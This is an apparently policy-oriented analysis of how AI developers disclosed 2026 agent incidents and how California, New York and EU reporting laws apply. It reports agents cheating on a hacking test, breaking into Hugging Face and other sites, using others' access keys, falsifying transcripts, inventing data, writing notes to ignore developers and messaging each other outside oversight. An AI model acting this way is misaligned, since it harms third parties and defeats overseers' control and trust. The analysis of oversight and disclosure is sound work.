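Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents responsible were its own.

OpenAI gave its account of the incident in a technical report published in August. Its agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on a hacking test. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's servers, and on 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. When they contacted Hugging Face, it said it had found the name of an OpenAI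 server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public the next day.

OpenAI disclosed its role quickly, but by then it had little to gain from silence. The victim had announced the break-in, was still investigating it, and held a record that pointed to OpenAI, so the probability of detection was close to 100%. Even a company acting purely out of self-interest would have disclosed this incident, so the disclosure is weak evidence of what OpenAI does when no victim is investigating.

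In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but it didn't mention that staff had seen warning signs for weeks. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the hacking test and an improvised message board the agents were using, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again within a day.

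First reports are often incomplete for innocent reasons, and OpenAI kept adding to its own. On 28 July it disclosed that its agents had also used accounts on four other services. In August it described some of the earlier activity at a security conference, and it gave a fuller account in its technical report on 26 August, where it conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Cruise, by contrast, told NHTSA ten days after its crash that nothing had changed.

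The technical report also shows how hard it can be to say when a company "knew" something. Responders had linked the activity to a message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or why it mattered. Similarly, at Cruise, the key fact was in a 77-person chat channel hours before some of the people who briefed officials knew it. OpenAI's detection date is about three weeks later if it depends on when the leaders knew rather than when the responders did.

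### What OpenAI knew about the wiki

The wiki case had no victim comparable to Hugging Face. DseWiki was a largely dormant German site for programmers. Its moderator started deleting the agents' pages in June, but the agents made backup copies. Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, of the research group Nightingale, found the activity in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. They gave their findings to Reuters, which published them on 4 September.

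The public knows some details of the case from records and OpenAI's statements, and others only from unnamed people who spoke to Seetharaman and Satter.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to the wiki | The wiki's public edit history |
| The agents belonged to OpenAI | Account names and server logs; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
| OpenAI staff visited the wiki after the episode | Nightingale's reading of the site's records |
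| OpenAI knew about the episode before the Reuters story | OpenAI's own statement strongly implies it |
| Officials had known for weeks | Two unnamed people |
| They kept quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face fallout | The same two people |
| Attempts to widen OpenAI's internal inquiry met resistance, including from legal advisers | Four unnamed people; OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged investigation |
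| The date on which OpenAI learned of the episode | Unknown |

A spokesperson told Reuters that OpenAI couldn't respond to findings it hadn't seen, since Reuters and the researchers had refused to share them in advance. But the spokesperson also said that the German activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and wouldn't have belonged in a report on that incident. The next day OpenAI posted a statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* printed in full. In it, OpenAI said it had seen the episode as another case of misalignment like those it had already made public. The more natural reading is that OpenAI had looked at the episode before the story came out and decided that it didn't need separate disclosure, though it could have reached that judgement overnight, after seeing the story.

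The main fact, that OpenAI knew and said nothing in public, doesn't depend much on the unnamed sources, but they are the basis for the claims about how long it stayed silent and why. There are only two of them, and they may have had grievances. Someone who lost an argument about how far to investigate could sincerely describe an ordinary disagreement over priorities as resistance. No emails or meeting notes have become public, so outsiders can't check the sources' account as they could with Cruise.

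OpenAI's denial is also narrower than the allegation. Reuters' four sources said that the resistance came from others inside OpenAI, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied only that its legal team had discouraged investigation, which leaves open whether executives or research managers did. This may read too much into one sentence from a press office, but a company's lawyers have a reason to want a narrow inquiry. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid account of what failed and when engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

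The first of OpenAI's two reasons for not disclosing the wiki episode was that it had already published similar cases. This is reasonable for a researcher, who learns much more from the first example of a new behaviour than from the tenth. But not disclosing later cases doesn't help a site owner whose pages the agents have overrun, and it hides how often the behaviour occurs. A carmaker that had told NHTSA about one kind of braking fault would still have to report the next crash that fault caused. The wiki case also differed in scale, as the agents continued for about two months on somebody else's site.

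The second reason was that neither OpenAI nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that OpenAI had signed a European code of practice with reporting deadlines, though it agreed that a wiki full of agents' messages does not fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. The lack of a standard explains why OpenAI may not have felt obliged to disclose the incident, but not why it chose not to. No shared standard for this kind of behaviour existed in July either, yet OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in within a day of making the connection.

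According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that OpenAI refused to answer. Without the date OpenAI learned of the wiki, we can't tell whether it knew by then. If it didn't, the refusal was merely unhelpful. If it did, it kept quiet in response to a direct question, which is harder to defend than not volunteering the information.

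Whether the silence amounts to concealment also depends on who was entitled to know. A letter from two congressmen does not legally require an answer. The European Commission may have been legally entitled to a report, but it would not say when it received one. On the public evidence, OpenAI knowingly kept the episode from the public for some time, but nobody has yet established that it withheld the information from anyone entitled to it.

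### What the outside investigators agreed not to examine

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They read, or used software to analyse, about 1,300 full agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. Their 91-page report appeared on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

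METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about its limits. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, nearly all about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, or how OpenAI investigated it and planned to fix the problems. They also left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Looking into this might have led them to the wiki.

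The investigators could study the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost every transcript they read dated from 7 July or later. This period excluded late May, when a team at OpenAI first noticed agents on the internet, and 14 to 21 July, when OpenAI discovered its role and decided what to say. It included the alert of 27 June, but the investigators had agreed not to judge OpenAI's own response, which covered what staff did about the alert. The only public account of who at OpenAI knew what from May to July is OpenAI's, which METR did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

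Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job, but that their report barely covered OpenAI's organisational failures. He called "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it" an open question.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR states that OpenAI made no removals that mattered to the conclusions other than those noted in its report. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the incident, and METR acknowledges it couldn't rule out that the model had misled it.

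METR explains in a footnote to its report that it needs good relations with AI companies. It knew that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and it says this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. This is a milder form of the problem with Gujarat's factory auditors, who depended on the factories for their next job. The companies METR investigates don't pay it, but it needs their permission to investigate.

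In another footnote, METR reports that several OpenAI researchers said the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. The footnote was published nine days before the Reuters story and doesn't mention the wiki, and the researchers may have meant only boards on OpenAI's own servers. But it shows that people at OpenAI had recognised the pattern by August, and that outsiders could learn about it before they learned about the wiki, its most visible example.

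### OpenAI's voluntary framework

On 16 September, twelve days after the Reuters story, OpenAI announced how it would report such cases in future. Any employee may flag a suspected case, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then review it and put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Target for telling the public |
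|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer, with no fixed time |

OpenAI may publish a short notice before it finishes investigating, but legal or security obligations can delay the details. Employees who argue for disclosing a case and are overruled can take it to senior leadership.

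If the account from Reuters' sources is correct, the right to escalate is an improvement, because people who wanted a wider inquiry would now have a recognised way to ask for one. But that route ends with senior leadership, who would probably have made the original decision to keep quiet. No outsider helps decide what to publish or sees the cases OpenAI withholds.

The framework also probably would not have led to earlier disclosure of the wiki case. The site belonged to a third party and the episode was complicated, so reviewers could have put it on the track without a deadline. They might have issued an early notice, but nothing obliged them to. The two tracks with deadlines suit simpler cases that mainly affect OpenAI itself. Those deadlines could be valuable, because outsiders are least likely to discover such cases and would probably never hear of them without a report. However, outsiders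 cannot tell whether OpenAI meets the deadlines unless it also publishes when employees flagged each case.

OpenAI's criteria for disclosing a case are loose. The company says it favours openness even when it isn't sure that a case matters, and that it hopes to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. Broad criteria make it harder to dismiss an awkward case as unimportant, but only if reviewers apply them as generously as OpenAI describes.

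Along with the framework, OpenAI published six cases:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own working notes, including one to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such notes.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol models tried to hide mistakes and made up missing historical data.
- A model looked for other people's exposed access keys and, when it still couldn't get the information it wanted, invented a company's earnings figures.
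- Models uploaded data and an image to public websites without asking the user.
- Models in separate training exercises swapped answers through an internal server.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public websites, although their instructions limited them to local files.

The case of the internal server resembles activity that OpenAI had already described in August, so not all of this was new. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* states that the company observed the six cases in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin report that the earliest took place in October 2025. If both are right, OpenAI took at least four and a half months to notice that case.

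A month later, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that they involved financial, medical and government data, and that OpenAI had classed two as "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months afterwards. A working disclosure policy should lead a company to publish serious cases that nobody outside had noticed, as OpenAI did here, and doing so brought it more bad headlines. But a target of six or 12 business days does not prevent long delays when an incident goes unnoticed in the logs for months.

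### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police is an example of the same problem, with clearer dates. In July, one of its models sent the police a false tip about a homicide during a test. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer reports that the police complained about a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Most of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about it, and the company then took perhaps two weeks at most to tell the police, so a faster reporting procedure could have saved only a small part of the delay.

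The visa applications came from a similar mistake. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but couldn't load it, so it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that 20 times. The department processed none of the applications. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and published it with other unintended actions on 9 October.

That timing fits poorly with one prediction of the theory, that a company has an especially strong incentive to hide bad news around a public share sale. Anthropic filed for such a sale later the same month. It may have disclosed because it valued openness. But US law lets investors sue over important facts that a company knew and left out of such a filing, so the weeks before the sale may have been when disclosure would hurt Anthropic least.

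Anthropic's earlier disclosures, between 30 July and 9 September, covered four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, while a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had broken into another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. Both developers confirmed the incidents.

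### Why the disclosures came together

Four leading developers acknowledged break-ins within about two months of Hugging Face's announcement. Rivals may have followed OpenAI's lead, as other banks followed Citibank in admitting bad loans. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, a rival could present its own break-in as another example of an industry-wide problem. Anthropic published its first cases nine days later.

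But the companies may have been looking for such incidents for the first time. Before July, few people had thought to search months of test records for agents that had reached the internet. The Hugging Face incident gave every developer an obvious reason to do so. A company that first finds an incident in August can't have been hiding it in June. The Philadelphia tip fits this explanation well, because Anthropic didn't detect it until September.

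Detection dates are the best way to tell the two explanations apart. If companies knew about incidents before 21 July and published them afterwards, OpenAI's disclosure probably made it less damaging to speak. If they detected the incidents afterwards, the disclosure probably prompted them to look. Both can be true of the same company, since a rival's report makes silence look worse and also shows engineers what to search for. Incidents may also have become more common. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that models' abilities had grown faster than the company expected.

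The wiki incident is evidence that the first explanation is incomplete. By late August, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged their own incidents. If a rival's disclosure makes it easy to speak, OpenAI should have found the wiki incident easy to mention, especially since it was milder. Yet it waited until Reuters published the story. One possible reason is that a second incident can do more damage than a first, which looks like an accident, because it suggests that the company has lost control of its agents. Reuters' two sources gave a similar explanation when they said that executives were still dealing with the Hugging Face fallout.

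OpenAI's disclosure also prompted outsiders to search for incidents themselves. Von Arx and Byrd were searching the web for agents about a month after Hugging Face made the news, and others joined in after the two published. Suppose a hidden incident would cost a company $100 million if it became public, and volunteer searchers raise the chance of that from 10% to 60%. The extra penalty for concealment needed to make reporting cheaper then falls from $900 million to about $67 million. A developer that knows about an incident on a public website therefore has more reason to disclose it after a rival's scandal than before, however it expects the public to react. The effect is much weaker for an incident that stayed on the company's own servers, where volunteers can't look.

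Companies had also disclosed some incidents before this. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 that Anthropic had described in the technical documents it publishes with new models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two that companies had shared anonymously. Few people outside the field read such documents, so disclosing an incident there carries little risk. Like carmakers that monitor their cars closely, AI companies that disclose more can look worse in comparisons. Anthropic has seven times as many incidents as OpenAI among these disclosures, but this may reflect how much each company published rather than how its models behaved. The two anonymous cases suggest that companies will share more when nobody can trace an incident back to them.

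### Incidents that nobody has found

The table includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it can't show what share of all incidents the companies disclosed. METR's list comes with a warning that companies may have failed to report or catch much worse incidents. When The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 cases and the wiki was not yet public.

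Events after the Reuters story suggest that the gap was large. Volunteers started finding other sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). By 9 September they had identified at least 12 more, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Agents had made nearly 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. On text-sharing sites, they had exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. They had also used other people's exposed access keys to get public crime figures from an FBI site. The researchers attributed all this to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Fortune. Most of these episodes did little harm, but a handful of volunteers found them in days using only public information,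 while OpenAI had its own records to search.

If OpenAI published a full list of the sites its agents had used, researchers could compare it with the volunteers' list and estimate how many sites appear on neither, as Boden and Ozonoff did with workplace injuries. The estimate would probably be too low, because busy sites with public histories would be more likely to appear on both lists. It would also be much less useful if OpenAI compiled its list after reading the volunteers' list.

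No independent list exists of incidents that stay inside a company, and the company's own list may be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. The falsifications it caught were small experiments and easy to spot. It saw no agent succeed in erasing its records afterwards, though it couldn't rule this out. A developer that searches its logs in good faith may still miss an incident because the agents involved have altered them.

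## What AI incident laws require and which events they missed

California's SB 53 already required AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it didn't cover the break-in. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* called SB 53 the first law of its kind in the country. The European Union's AI Act also requires reports, and OpenAI told EU officials about both Hugging Face and the German wiki. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

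The table compares AI incident laws in California, New York and the EU. The California column follows AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law as passed. The New York column follows the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Article 55 and its code of practice |
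|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | The same four categories | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; the same 24-hour rule | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
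| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Public access | None to reports; yearly totals from 2027 | None to reports; yearly totals from 2028 | Confidentiality rules apply |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
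| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who manage critical safety risks | No section of its own | EU whistleblower directive |

In December 2026, then, developers had a duty to report in California and the EU but not yet in New York or Illinois.

### How California narrowed its definition

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
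- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- A model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by evading its developer's or user's control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

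Only the deception category in SB 53 can cover a near miss. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), shows that earlier drafts covered much more.

| | Draft of July 2025 | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights | Always reportable | Only if it causes death or injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or injury |
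| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside tests designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Casualties for a catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than 50 |

The lower casualty threshold widened the law slightly, but the other changes narrowed it much more. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that lawmakers had made cuts to address opponents' concerns and that some categories now covered only events that "actually result in harm". Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

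The change to the first category is probably the most surprising. If a developer discovers that a foreign government has copied its best model, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell California until the theft has hurt someone, which is too late for a report to do much to prevent the harm.

Anthropic supported the bill, but business groups wanted to weaken it further. According to *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive. They also said companies may not know all the facts within 15 days, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. A grace period makes sense for paperwork errors, but unless it excluded deliberate failures to report, a company caught hiding an incident could avoid the fine by filing the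 missing report. The complaint about the deadline is weaker, because the law requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in didn't count

OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody reported an injury, and nothing suggests that the damage approached $1 billion. California told reporters that the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

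KQED's second reason, that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, overstates the exclusion. It appears only in the deception category and covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. If the agents had injured someone, OpenAI would have had to report it even if it happened during a test.

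The best argument that SB 53 did apply rests on that same category. METR found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, and someone could describe that as deceiving OpenAI to defeat its monitoring. But the falsified parts that METR caught were minor, and OpenAI would also have had to conclude that they showed a materially higher risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The law sets no test for this and leaves the first decision to the developer, so two honest companies could reach different answers from the same logs, as with disengagement reports.

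The Office of Emergency Services has said that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable for ordinary hacking, which other laws already cover, but less convincing here, because the intruder was the developer's own model, attacking a company that nobody had told it to attack. The legislature also listed AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers in its findings at the start of SB 53.

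OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident under the July 2025 draft. That version covered loss of control that caused financial or property damage, and Hugging Face had to shut down an intrusion that used stolen credentials and investigate what the agents had reached. So whether California's law covered the most serious AI incident of its first year seems to have depended on the late amendments.

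Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong and that he had worked hard to produce something the governor would sign. By September he was more critical, and Pho reported that Wiener thought Governor Gavin Newsom had made a mistake by vetoing his broader bill, SB 1047, in favour of a law that missed the OpenAI hack.

### The other incidents of 2026

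The wiki incident is an easier case under SB 53. Agents filled a dormant site with their own pages but injured nobody, so OpenAI did not have to report it to California unless the company found deception serious enough for the fourth category. Even the July 2025 draft might not have covered the incident, since the damage was mostly the time a moderator lost.

The next table applies the texts to the incidents that companies acknowledged between July and October. Apart from the two answers on Hugging Face, the table's answers are interpretations of the legal wording, and a regulator with the full logs could disagree.

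| Incident | Reportable in California? | Reportable in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents took over an internal server | Probably not | Probably not, since the harm stayed inside the company |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Yes, according to two lawyers |
| OpenAI's agents took over the wiki | Almost certainly not | Doubtful, though OpenAI reported it |
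| An unreleased OpenAI model wrote itself notes to ignore its developers | Arguable, as deception | Probably not |
| OpenAI's four cases with financial, medical and government data | Probably not | Possible, if people's rights were seriously affected |
| Anthropic, Meta and Google models broke into other companies | Probably not | Depends on the damage and on whether the model was on the market |
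| Anthropic's model sent a false police tip and visa applications | Probably not | Doubtful |

OpenAI classed two of its four data cases as "critical", but that label does not by itself make them critical safety incidents in law.

California may still have learned something about these events. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Their published safety frameworks must also cover the risk that a model will get around oversight. A candid summary for the summer of 2026 would presumably have mentioned agents that reached the internet without permission. But a summary of risks can leave out individual events, and the public can't read it.

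### Faster reports of the same events in New York

New York also narrowed its law. According to Cozen O'Connor's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 had a wider trigger, covering some autonomous behaviour and failures of a developer's controls. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. Hochul signed it on the understanding that the legislature would change it. Her memorandum complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

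Hochul's complaint has some merit. A rule that counts any unrequested behaviour by a model could produce thousands of reports about trivial mistakes, and the useful ones might go unread. But New York solved this problem by copying California's four categories word for word, so the RAISE Act would have excluded the Hugging Face incident for the same reasons if it had been in force last July.

New York's deadline is much better designed, though. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or, if sooner, when it learns enough to establish a reasonable belief that one has. California's 15 days start on "discovering" the incident, a word that SB 53 doesn't define. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so if agents had injured someone at Hugging Face, a report would have been due by 23 July in New York and by 4 August in California. A company that delayed its conclusions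 until the end of a long investigation could also argue that California's 15 days hadn't started, which would be much harder to argue in New York.

Neither law specifies which employees' knowledge counts as the developer's. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's responders knew about the agents' message board before the company's incident leaders did. In a similar case, a developer could claim that it had no reasonable belief that an incident had occurred until someone senior heard about it.

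Both states also make corrections optional. A developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report", whereas NHTSA requires updates. This is a particularly odd choice for New York, where developers have only 72 hours to investigate and will often file before they know what happened.

The state could fix this without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets the office that runs the scheme write rules and consider further reporting, including information about what happened after an incident. The office does not appear to have issued any implementing rules by early December. It is very new, having made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies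 Report Disasters*).

### Secrecy, fines and employees

Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. This should make developers somewhat more willing to file, because a report won't automatically become a news story. But officials can pass reports to other parts of government, including those that might punish the company. Neither state's incident-reporting law contains a safe harbour for a developer that reports promptly. The exemption also doesn't, on its face, stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its copy of a report.

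Any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to California, so the researchers who found the wiki could have reported it. The state must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates. A smaller developer of an equally powerful model has the same duty to report an incident but faces no fine under either law for failing to do so. This matters because a small company may have more to lose from one incident and fewer people who would notice if it didn't report.

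Even for large developers, the fines are small. By the earlier arithmetic, if a hidden incident has a 50% chance of coming out, a $1 million fine makes reporting cheaper only when the incident would cost the developer less than $1 million. Neither law treats each day of silence as a separate violation, as the federal crash-reporting rules do. A court can set the amount according to severity, but a developer that reports a year late faces the same maximum as one that reports a day late. Neither law lets the state suspend a developer for failing to report, the sanction that hurt Cruise most. New York requires large developers to register before they operate a frontier model there, but the penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day.

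A developer can also be fined for breaking its own published safety framework or for making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These provisions might cover some events that the incident definition misses. For example, if a company promised in its framework to report every escape from a test environment, failing to report one could be a violation, which gives the company a reason to promise little.

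SB 53 gives employees more protection. A developer may not punish covered staff for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send each employee who uses it a monthly update on their response.

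These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across the wiki in a log would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protected subject matter is also limited, and a dormant website full of agents' messages is hard to describe as a specific danger of catastrophe. SB 53 doesn't protect people for talking to a journalist, as Reuters' unnamed sources did.

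Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protected group. The person who exposed the falsified inspection records at Tokyo Electric worked for a contractor. The July 2025 draft would have barred large developers from using contracts to keep outside firms that assessed their risks from going to the attorney general. That clause could have helped investigators in METR's position, who need a developer's permission for access and for what they publish.

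The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. New York's attorney general has tried to fill the gap by inviting AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wish, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

### What the EU counts as serious

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The law firm Freshfields points out that this duty is separate from the one in Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems, and that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't address Article 55.

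The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This is much broader than California's definition because it doesn't require a death and has no billion-dollar threshold. It is also vaguer. DLA Piper (2025) noted that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or loosely described, and that companies had complained about the confusion.

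A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets the deadlines. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The first report can have gaps as long as the company records them, and the company must then send updates every four weeks. These rules suit an AI incident better than either American law, because officials get an early warning without having to treat the first account as final.

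OpenAI told the AI Office about the intrusion at Hugging Face. The lawyers Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required it to, but that future incidents may fall outside the Act. The wording may explain the difference, since Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion and the code lists cyberattacks among the breaches that companies must report within five days. If the five days started when OpenAI made the connection, its report was due by 25 July.

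A slightly different break-in might not have qualified. The definition requires harm, and there would have been none if Hugging Face had blocked the agents at once. The Act also does not apply to research and testing on a model before its developer puts it on the market. KQED described the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that was still unreleased. If only the unreleased model had taken part, OpenAI could have argued that the Act didn't cover the test. A regulator might reply that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and that agents loose on the internet were operating in such conditions. But OpenAI never intended to test them there, and it isn't clear which argument would win.

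This is an awkward gap, since the incidents that most need reporting may involve unreleased models, which the Act covers least clearly.

The wiki incident shows why harm is a difficult test for reporting. The damage to a largely abandoned website was probably not "serious", but OpenAI reported it anyway. It may have read the law cautiously or wanted to be able to say that it had told someone. Either way, its report doesn't establish that the law required one.

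OpenAI also faced less risk of an EU fine than the table suggests. The duty to report had applied for almost a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the Commission could not fine model providers until August 2026.

### Federal requests without a federal law

The United States has no general law requiring AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that companies must instead consult rules written for other purposes. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents how safe its products are.

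None of these fits an AI developer's incident well. OpenAI had no listed shares in July, so the disclosure rules for listed companies didn't apply to it. Data-breach laws generally put the duty to notify on the company that held the data, so if the agents had taken customers' information, Hugging Face, the victim, would have had to notify them. The trade commission can act against deception, but that power doesn't require companies to volunteer information. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear obligation to disclose it if there was no breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors. Much of what OpenAI and Anthropic published in the autumn matches that description.

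In October 2026 a White House task force demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately. Three federal agencies (the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, and the technical standards agency NIST) have also published guidance that defines both a control incident and a near miss. Shared definitions would weaken OpenAI's excuse that the industry had no clear standard for cases like the wiki. They would also give companies a way to report events that caused no harm, which SB 53 mostly doesn't cover. But the guidance is voluntary, so a developer that disregards it breaks no federal law.

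No binding federal rule appears to have followed by early December. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more incidents in October, but both had been publishing them since July, so there is little reason to credit the task force.

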